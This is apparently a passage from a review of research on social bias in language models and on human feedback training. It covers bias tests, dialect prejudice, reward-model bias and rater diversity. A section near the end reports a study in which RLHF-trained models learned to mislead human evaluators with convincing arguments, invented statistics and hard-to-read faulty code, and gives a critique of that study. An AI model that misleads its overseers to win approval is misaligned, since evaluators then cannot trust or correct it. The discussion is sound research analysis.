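CrowS-Pairs is one of the tests that OpenAI ran on InstructGPT. Like StereoSet, it uses paired sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the second describes it as full of diligent people. The researcher records which sentence the model gives the higher probability. An unbiased model would give the stereotype the higher probability half the time.

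Pronoun tests check whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" must refer to the mechanic, but a model that associates mechanics with men may choose the customer. Winogender began as a test of this kind, but researchers can also simply compare versions of its sentences that use different pronouns, as they did for InstructGPT.

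Other experiments test for covert bias, which some researchers call implicit bias. They adapt psychology's implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words. Someone who links men with careers will tend to pair male names with "office" faster than female names. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so researchers ask them to choose the pairing instead. A model can reject a stereotype when a question states it openly and still follow it when the question looks harmless.

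In decision tests, researchers ask a model whom to hire or whether to convict, and change only a detail such as the person's name, age or dialect. These tests come closest to the harm people worry about, but the results depend on an invented scenario.

Researchers usually report an average over many items, which can hide biases that point in opposite directions. Suppose a test has 100 pairs about gender and 100 about race, and a model picks the stereotype in 60 of the gender pairs and 40 of the race pairs. It has picked the stereotype in half of the 200 pairs, so it looks neutral overall. In log-odds, where a negative number means a leaning towards the stereotype, the gender result is −0.41, the race result is +0.41 and the average is zero.

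### Dialect prejudice before and after human feedback

The best-known before-and-after test concerns African American English. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed language models tweets in this dialect and in standard American English, some of them with the same meaning. One version might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers then measured the probability the models assigned to words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference came from the text alone. For comparison, the researchers asked the models explicitly about African Americans.

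"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" compares GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The words each model most strongly associated with African Americans were rated from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the models were asked about African Americans directly, the average rating rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When dialect was the only cue to race, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, which is not a statistically significant difference.

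Dialect also affected decisions. Hofmann and colleagues presented models with imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. Across the models tested, the conviction rate was 69 per cent when the statement was in African American English and 62 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty 28 per cent of the time when the statement was in African American English and 23 per cent when it was in standard English.

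The researchers concluded that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice. Their figures support this, but the gap grew because overt prejudice fell. They did not find that feedback measurably worsened covert prejudice. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also commercial products that may differ in more than the use of feedback.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided that problem by training their own models. They applied three methods of preference training to Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, using the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. They also tried Mistral 7B as the base model, two other sets of preferences, and three passes through the data instead of one.

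Before the training runs, Llama 3 linked both very flattering and very insulting traits to African American English, and neutral ones to standard English. None of the runs changed this pattern much. One run made the average trait about 19 per cent more probable after tweets in African American English, relative to tweets in standard English with the same meaning. But the shift was nearly the same for every trait, so the pattern remained. When the tweets differed in meaning, almost every model still linked less prestigious jobs to African American English.

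These runs were small and adjusted only a limited set of added weights. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training after the base stage, showed a different pattern, linking nearly all traits, good and bad, to standard English. Heavier training can therefore shift a covert association, but here it did not produce a neutral model.

### Overt and covert associations

Other before-and-after tests cover more groups. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama 3.2 models on the crowdworkers' harmlessness comparisons and tested them every 100 steps. In the covert test, a model filled two blanks from a shuffled list of names, with one blank next to a good quality and the other next to a bad one, for example. In the overt test, it said how far it agreed with the stereotype written out in full. Agreement fell in both models, nearly to zero in the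 larger one, while the covert scores stayed about level.

Zhao and colleagues also tested six well-known models of the time and described their covert bias as strong. The scores for gender and occupation, between 73 and 100 per cent, support that description. The race results are weak evidence of bias, because the scores were only 27 to 46 per cent and a model that drew two names at random from five Black and five white ones would match the stereotype about 28 per cent of the time.

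Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that covert bias can grow even as overt bias falls. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. In the covert test, the model paired "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would give "black" the negative word half the time, but the base model gave it the negative word 64 per cent of the time and the trained model 91 per cent. On overt questions, biased answers fell from 50 to 8 per cent.

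They attribute the increase to the fact that "black" and "white" can also be colours. They examined the models' internal states and found that the trained version was less likely to represent the words as races when the context was unclear, which would explain why it did not apply what it had learned about avoiding racism. When they replaced the two words with names typical of Black and white Americans, the trained model chose the stereotype only 38.5 per cent of the time. The increase to 91 per cent therefore concerns two ambiguous words and does not show that the trained model treats Black people worse.

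### Following bias through each stage of training

Comparing a base model with a finished one cannot show which stage of training made the difference. The Allen Institute for AI releases saved copies of its OLMo models from every stage, so researchers can compare them stage by stage. After the base stage, these models are trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers, then by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check.

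Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet to test more than 780 saved copies of models from several families. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 7 per cent of base training, while the model was also acquiring basic language ability. Overall scores then stayed almost flat through all the later stages. Preferences for particular kinds of stereotype changed slightly, but not always in the same direction. Later training strengthened the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14 per cent in OLMo 2 and weakened it by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

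The researchers also scrambled the word that named the group, which disrupted the model's preference between the two sentences, and then restored the model's internal state at one point at a time. States copied from the base model restored the finished model's preference about as well as the finished model's own states did. This suggests that later training left the underlying associations in place. However, the test measured the probabilities of ready-made sentences, and a finished model might give a stereotype the same probability as before but still avoid it when answering a user. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters.

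A test that let the model write freely found a larger change. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four versions of OLMo 3 7B for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times in the final version. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, and the estimates for the three stages overlap enough that the later two may have added nothing.

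The differences between occupations remained despite this increase. If the base model wrote about a woman in half of its stories about an occupation, tripling the odds would raise that share to 75 per cent, but a share of 2 per cent would rise to only 6 per cent. Carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male, while for most other occupations the model wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce. An average score across all occupations could have made this look like progress.

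Training also changed the stories in which Gadhia and colleagues did state the worker's gender. Stories about men became clearly more varied in content at every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after supervised fine-tuning, but by the end of training they were no more varied than the base model's.

Hiring decisions are a harder test, because a good model should respond to qualifications and ignore everything else. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports an experiment on a single model, OLMo 3, in which age bias grew significantly during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the two later stages. The effect of applicants' qualifications also increased most during supervised fine-tuning, so the same stage made the model both better at the task and more biased.

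Researchers have tested more widely used models only as finished products. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI gave seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, about 45,000 prompts. When the models had to choose which race fitted a description, they refused 13.6 per cent of the time if the description was negative and 3.4 per cent if it was positive. For Indian castes, the figures were 8.7 and 1.0 per cent. Calling a high caste pure implies much the same ranking as calling a low caste polluted, but the models rarely refused the first.

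Kumar and colleagues also conclude that safety training hides bias in open questions and leaves it in indirect ones. Some of their results show the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotype every time when it answered open questions about whom to favour, and 57 per cent of the time when it completed sentences. The study also did not compare the models with earlier versions, so it cannot show that training caused any of these patterns.

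### Better reward models are not always less biased

If a reward model scores stereotypes higher, it can pass that preference on to a model trained with it. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models that can score answers and examined five leading reward models in detail. All five do well on RewardBench, the standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

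The five reward models also did well when there was an agreed right answer. They preferred the safe reply to the unsafe one 84 to 92 per cent of the time, and the action that followed a social norm 88 to 95 per cent of the time. They scored 70 to 75 per cent on questions about ethical reasoning. The model with the highest RewardBench score was not the best on any of the three tests. Four of the five had their lowest safety scores on discrimination, between 76 and 86 per cent.

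The ethics result depends heavily on how the researchers posed the questions. On everyday moral judgements, the highest-ranked model chose correctly 39 per cent of the time with the original prompt and 99.6 per cent when the prompt included an instruction. The low overall scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models grasp ethics.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez used StereoSet to test whether each reward model scored a stereotypical sentence higher than one that contradicted the stereotype. The table shows their log-odds, converted into percentages, for Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models.

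| Stereotype about | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because the biases cancel out. The other leading models were broadly similar. All five favoured gender stereotypes and four favoured stereotypes about professions, but four favoured the opposite of racial stereotypes. All five leaned against religious stereotypes, but with so few pairs the result was statistically significant for only one. Among the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider group, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

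Among the 24 models with a RewardBench score, those with higher scores tended to do better on safety, morality and ethics. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The score had almost no correlation with the size of a model's gender bias on Winogender (−0.09). Higher-scoring models avoided stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more often, but this link disappeared among models from the same base-model family. The choice of base model may therefore explain it better than the quality of the feedback.

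Results can also differ between two tests of the same bias, or between two wordings of the same test. ArmoRM-8B showed no preference between "he" and "she" on Winogender, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five leading models, choosing them about two-thirds of the time. Skywork-8B preferred the male version of a Winogender sentence 73 per cent of the time, but only 61 per cent when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion. A developer who relied on one test with one wording could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

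Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model less useful. InternLM2-7B was the only one of the five reward models that leaned against stereotypes overall. In 56 per cent of pairs, it also scored an irrelevant sentence higher than a stereotypical one that fitted the context, whereas the other four scored the fitting sentence higher in 87 to 95 per cent. This behaviour disappeared when the prompt included an explicit instruction. The researchers did not train any language models with these reward models, so it is unknown how far the biases would carry over to such models.

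### Changing the training data instead

If models learn most of their stereotypes in base training, the training text is an obvious place to intervene. Yahia and colleagues found some support for this when they counted how often the words in each stereotype appeared together in a model's training text. The model tended to show a stronger preference for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often, and this link emerged early in training.

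A developer can *rebalance* training text by removing sources or changing their proportions. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with one billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Changing the proportions of two large collections produced no steady trend. On StereoSet, the models chose the stereotype 61.0 per cent of the time with only the first collection and 61.9 per cent with only the second, but 63.5 per cent when the second made up three-quarters of the mixture.

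Filtering for quality was just as unpredictable. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the preference for stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs by 3.7 percentage points in one collection and lowered it by 1.9 in another. These effects are small. When the researchers compared ten somewhat smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and run training, scores on the same test varied by up to 3.9 points, and by 19 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. The filter also selected for general quality, and well-written text can contain as many stereotypes as badly written text.

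Counterfactual examples target a bias more directly. For each training sentence, the developer adds a copy with the group swapped, such as "The engineer finished her shift" for "The engineer finished his shift". Each occupation then appears equally often with male and female pronouns. Word counts correlate with model preferences, which suggests that adding these examples during base training should help, but the correlation cannot show by how much.

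Word counts may be a poor guide in later stages of training. Gadhia and colleagues found 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones overall in the examples used for OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning, but most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither figure explains why the odds of a female worker more than doubled during that stage, so balancing the counts might not produce the result a developer expects.

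Swapping is also harder when the cue is a way of speaking rather than a single word. Barnhart and colleagues came close to a swap for dialect by having GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the crowdworkers' comparisons into African American English. They trained one model on the translations alone and another on an equal mixture of translated and original text. Both models linked traits and jobs somewhat more to African American English than before, but the general pattern of associations persisted. The translations exposed the models to more of the dialect, but did not present the same request in both dialects to teach the models to treat the writers equally.

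### Preference learning against supervised examples

Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with preference learning on a task about job stereotypes. People often describe engineers as ambitious and nurses as kind. The task was to complete a sentence such as "The engineer was" in 8 to 15 words, using at least one word from each of two ten-word lists, one for assertiveness (such as "ambitious") and one for warmth (such as "caring"). The prompt did not mention this requirement, so the model had to learn it from training.

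Mahesh trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 750 balanced sentences, which a program had generated from 18 templates, and another by DPO on 750 pairs, each with a balanced sentence marked as better than an unbalanced one. Mahesh repeated each training run three times and tested the resulting models on 20 occupations, five of which were not in the training data. The comparison also included a method that forces a smaller model, GPT-2 Large, to use the required words, and one that removes information about gender from the Llama model's internal states.

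| Method | Sentences with both kinds of word | Different word pairs, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 99.9% | 100 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 4.5% | 24 |
| Forcing the words | 100% | 13 |
| Removing gender information | 0.1% | 4 |

About two-thirds of the sentences from the DPO model contained neither kind of word. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between the balanced and the unbalanced sentence in each pair. The model can do this by making the unbalanced sentence less probable, without making the balanced one common. Removing gender information also failed, because it stripped out almost all the descriptive words, balanced or not.

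This striking result comes from a test that strongly favoured supervised examples. The templates contained the same 20 words that the scoring program searched for, so the supervised model only had to reproduce what it had seen. Its learning rate was also four times higher than the DPO model's, so it changed more at each step. No people judged the sentences, and the DPO model never received feedback on its own outputs. The score counts descriptive words and does not measure whether a model treats men and women differently.

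Mahesh argues that preference methods in general, including RLHF, cannot teach a requirement of the form "both A and B" because they only rank answers, but the experiment does not show this. If raters consistently preferred sentences with both kinds of word, a reward model could learn to score the combination highly. Reinforcement learning could then make such sentences more common, if the model sometimes wrote them. The models that Mahesh tested without extra training almost never wrote such sentences, so there was little for preferences or a filter to select.

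Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence for supervised examples, because their examples did not contain the answers to the test. They wrote 431 questions that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, each with a reply that treated the words as races. After training on these, the 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct gave "black" the negative word 42 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent, and overt bias fell too. The researchers got the best results by changing only the model's earlier layers. When they changed only the later layers or every layer, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best version.

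This experiment also shows how the two remedies can work together. Meta had already trained the model to avoid racist answers, and the new examples taught it to recognise more situations in which that training applied. However, the order and content of the training may matter. When Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 100,000 general-purpose supervised examples, unrelated to bias, before preference training, its covert associations shifted only about a third as far as they did without those examples. Neither study compared the combination with each remedy alone at equal cost, a comparison developers would need before choosing.

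### Which biases each remedy can reach

Feedback can correct only the faults that raters notice and penalise. Training most clearly reduced faults visible in a single answer, such as open agreement with a stereotype. Uneven proportions across many answers are harder to correct. If a base model makes 98 per cent of the carpenters in its stories men, and stories about male and female carpenters receive equal rewards, the RLHF formula leaves that proportion unchanged.

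Asking raters to favour stories about women would not solve this. To split the carpenters evenly, the preference would have to raise the odds of a woman 49-fold. Applied to artists who were already evenly split, the same preference would make 98 per cent of them women. Raters would need a different preference for each occupation, which they could work out only by looking at many stories together. A developer could make this possible by asking them to judge sets of answers instead of single ones.

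Raters also cannot see dialect prejudice in a single answer, because they would need to compare it with the model's answer to the same request in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Such examples could be created, but raters who share the prejudice may not penalise it even when they see both answers.

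Supervised and counterfactual examples can address covert associations and uneven proportions because they do not depend on a rater spotting the problem in each answer. But someone must first identify the bias and decide what the correct pattern is. Examples that balance men and women do not reduce bias against older job applicants, and a new bias against them may even appear. Developers can remove or filter whole data sources without identifying each bias first, but this changes many associations at once, and they cannot yet predict which way each will move.

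## Studies of the people who give feedback

The value of human feedback depends on who the raters are and what they can check. To study this, researchers have recorded raters' backgrounds alongside their judgements and counted how often raters approve wrong answers.

### A small and similar group

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. Most relied on fewer than 100 people. These were overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34 and with master's degrees. Only nine of the 50 papers described their raters properly. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing principles or judging results.

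Even within these small groups, a few people did most of the rating. Twenty people supplied 80 per cent of the feedback that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Barnhart and colleagues' result on covert dialect prejudice came mainly from models trained on this feedback, so it depends heavily on what about 20 people chose to reward. The review includes only papers found by February 2023, so it may not describe how companies recruit raters now.

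### How much raters differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to find out whether the choice of raters matters. Participants first answered questions about their background and values, then talked to chatbots, mostly about their values or controversial subjects. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

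The ranking of the models changed with the raters. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Some of it reflects what people chose to talk about. But even people who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, disagreed about the answers.

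No model was the favourite of most people. In the American sample, even the most popular one would be the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when shown beside three others picked at random, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of 10 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that the population disliked. When 100 white Americans chose, the population's average satisfaction was slightly higher than when a representative panel chose, but non-white Americans were less satisfied.

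PRISM covers some regions thinly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a later analysis of its data, counts only one African country and two South American ones, so the result for Africa may mostly describe a single country. All the participants spoke English.

A larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), had 23,404 people compare 28 models in pairs, but covered only the US and UK. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so small differences in their ranks mean little. All three researchers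 work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and benefits if developers believe that recruitment matters.

Participants in both studies chose their own topics. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers from a common pool, all on gender-related topics. Men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 per cent more than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of five-point ratings. They probably describe the odds of a higher rating, so the differences in average scores would be smaller.

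People within each group disagreed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. It did not exceed 0.44 in any group that Ali and colleagues examined. So a panel with the right mix of groups can still miss many of the views within them.

### Preferences that none of the answers express

Varied raters are of limited use if they have to choose between similar answers. For example, a bereaved user who would like a religious reply cannot pick one if every answer offered is secular.

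Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this problem with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected some answers to express opposing values on two scales, secular versus traditional and self-expression versus "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security). In every country, preferences spread widely around the middle of both scales.

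The researchers then gave 21 language models the same requests and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. This range matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four answers to a request, at least one was traditional 15 per cent of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30 per cent of the time.

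Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent. The more varied answers also made the values easier to teach. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of answers expressed a chosen value hardly any better than before, while those fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat the original model in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment tests whether the answers are varied enough to learn from, but not how well people choose between them.

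Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, whereas Anthropic's older dataset came from 115 people and is entirely in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of Community Alignment's prompts, so researchers can see whether a split vote reflects a consistent minority.

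### How one averaged score overrides a minority

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody. Suppose A is a blunt answer and B a tactful one. Most people choose A 70 per cent of the time, while a minority choose B 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the results of the Bradley-Terry and RLHF formulas for panels with different shares of this minority. It assumes that the model starts by giving A and B equally often and that the penalty for drifting from this starting point has a weight of 0.1.

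| Minority's share of the raters | Raters' choices that go to A | Trained model's answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 58% | 96% |
| 30% | 52% | 69% |
| 50% | 40% | 2% |

When the minority makes up a fifth of the panel, it gets the answer it wants only 4 per cent of the time. The reward model ranks A first, and this ranking matches 70 per cent of the majority's choices and 10 per cent of the minority's. Overall agreement is 58 per cent, and a developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the raters were careless. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not change the result.

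A real reward model also takes the request as input, so it can learn to favour tact when the wording shows that the user wants it. Otherwise it cannot tell the two groups apart. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between raters, cites research showing that training on pooled labels rewards a model for a decisive choice as much when raters are divided as when they agree.

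People may also be happy with more than one answer. Malaysia's independence, for example, can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions on which Malaysians might differ. Each question had three answers, and three people accepted or rejected each answer. For 79 per cent of the questions, most judges accepted at least two answers, so keeping only the most popular one would have discarded an answer that most of them accepted.

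This figure is weaker evidence of shared cultural viewpoints than it appears. The participants accepted 65 per cent of the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, which could have given two acceptable answers nearly equal scores.

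### Errors that raters miss

Even a perfectly representative panel can reward wrong answers. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, 10 per cent of comparisons ended in a tie when people picked an overall winner, but 65 per cent did when they judged trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary conversation may not show which of two models is safer, so people can firmly prefer one without learning whether it is the safer one.

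People's stated priorities are also a poor guide to how they choose. In PRISM's survey, participants gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. But these priorities were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer.

Petrova and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that help explain this. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters under-report factual errors and that an assertive tone sways them. Li and colleagues found that people favour answers that support their own position and are less sensitive to mistakes, whereas advanced language models put more weight on correctness. The formal analysis of sycophancy starts from rater biases of this kind.

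Training on approval might also make errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They trained small models using two reward models for the questions and a pair of simple tests for the programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

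| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but their mistakes became more convincing. When answering questions, they learned to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness does not explain the result.

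In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the training questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

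Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team argued that cutting long texts is common in training. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

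The original experiment still shows that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained to seem right. Its error rates are not good estimates for RLHF in general, because the training signal contained little information about which answers were correct. They are more relevant to tasks where raters cannot check the facts.

Helping raters check answers can reduce the problem. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used questions from the same collection of stories. Two models argued for opposing answers, using quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges who could not read the story were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate.

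In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Raters preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject correct code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such aids have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

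### Bias that people absorb from AI

Raters can also pick up a bias from the system they are judging. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this with 1,401 people. In one experiment, people glanced at a group of 12 faces and decided whether it looked more happy or more sad. They chose "more sad" about 53 per cent of the time, a slight bias. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it about 65 per cent of the time.

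Other people then did the task and saw the algorithm's answer after giving their own. Over time, their first answers also moved towards "more sad". The effect was stronger than when participants saw other people's answers. In another experiment, participants saw an image generator's pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men. Afterwards, they more often chose a white man as the person most likely to have that job.

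The influence can also be useful, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm on a different task became more accurate themselves. These short laboratory tasks do not show how long the effects last or how strong they are among professional raters. But they support the assumption in Wei and colleagues' mathematical work that people's preferences move towards what a model produces.

### Human review of individual decisions

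Reviewing an AI system's individual recommendations does not by itself change the system, so evidence about this kind of oversight differs from evidence about feedback used in training. Both, however, rely on people to spot discrimination.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI, which discriminated, or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI's recommendations, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

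The Commission's own accounts of the result differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often, and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Both descriptions can be true if people seldom followed either system. But the advice must have had some influence, because gender bias fell when the advice came from the fair AI.

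A reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a decision was fair. If a company used approved decisions as training data, it could label discriminatory decisions as correct and add the reviewers' own prejudices. But the experiment did not test whether feedback can reduce bias during training, because nobody retrained either AI. Developers can also have raters compare matched cases, whereas a reviewer sees one case at a time.

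### Broader recruitment and different ways of counting

The most obvious remedy is to recruit a wider range of people, and PRISM's simulated panels suggest that this can protect groups a narrow panel would overlook. But in the example of blunt and tactful answers, raising the minority to half of the panel made the model override the original majority instead. Wider recruitment can make the average more representative, but a single average still cannot satisfy both groups.

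Researchers can also struggle to find people to give feedback. For *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset about values around the world, researchers recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific. They also wanted evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific did not have enough participants there.

Publishing individual ratings helps others find disagreement that an average hides. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally gave only the average of five people's scores and later added the individual scores.

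Ali and colleagues tested how different ways of handling disagreement between raters affect training. They prepared the same toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
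| Use one rating per answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers, so requiring unanimity discarded most of the data. Averaging also hides disagreement, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The results are therefore stronger evidence against discarding ratings than for keeping minority views separate.

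*RE-PO* (2025) takes the opposite approach and gives less weight to raters whose choices seem unreliable. On a dataset with 227 raters, this raised a Llama model's score on a standard chat benchmark from 36.7 to 41.1. The method should help when those raters are careless. But a rater who consistently holds an unusual view may also look unreliable, and a higher benchmark score would not show that the method had given their view less weight.

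### Separate models for different groups

Developers could instead train a separate model for each group. Ali and colleagues did this, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white and Black raters' ratings differed by 0.046. All three differences are smaller than the 0.084 difference between training on every toxicity rating and training on the majority vote.

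In the example, separate reward models would give the minority tactful answers almost every time. But the system would have to know which group each user belonged to, and people in the majority chose the tactful answer 30 per cent of the time. A model tuned to an individual does not rely on group membership, but it could learn to repeat that person's mistaken beliefs. Separate models also cannot settle how a system should treat job applicants or borrowers, because those decisions need common rules.

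### Public deliberation and public feedback

In the *Collective Constitutional AI* project (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, then trained a model on the result. In a later test, this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. Participants mostly voted on short statements, with little face-to-face discussion. Kirk and colleagues note that people who discuss a question as a group may reach different conclusions from people asked one at a time.

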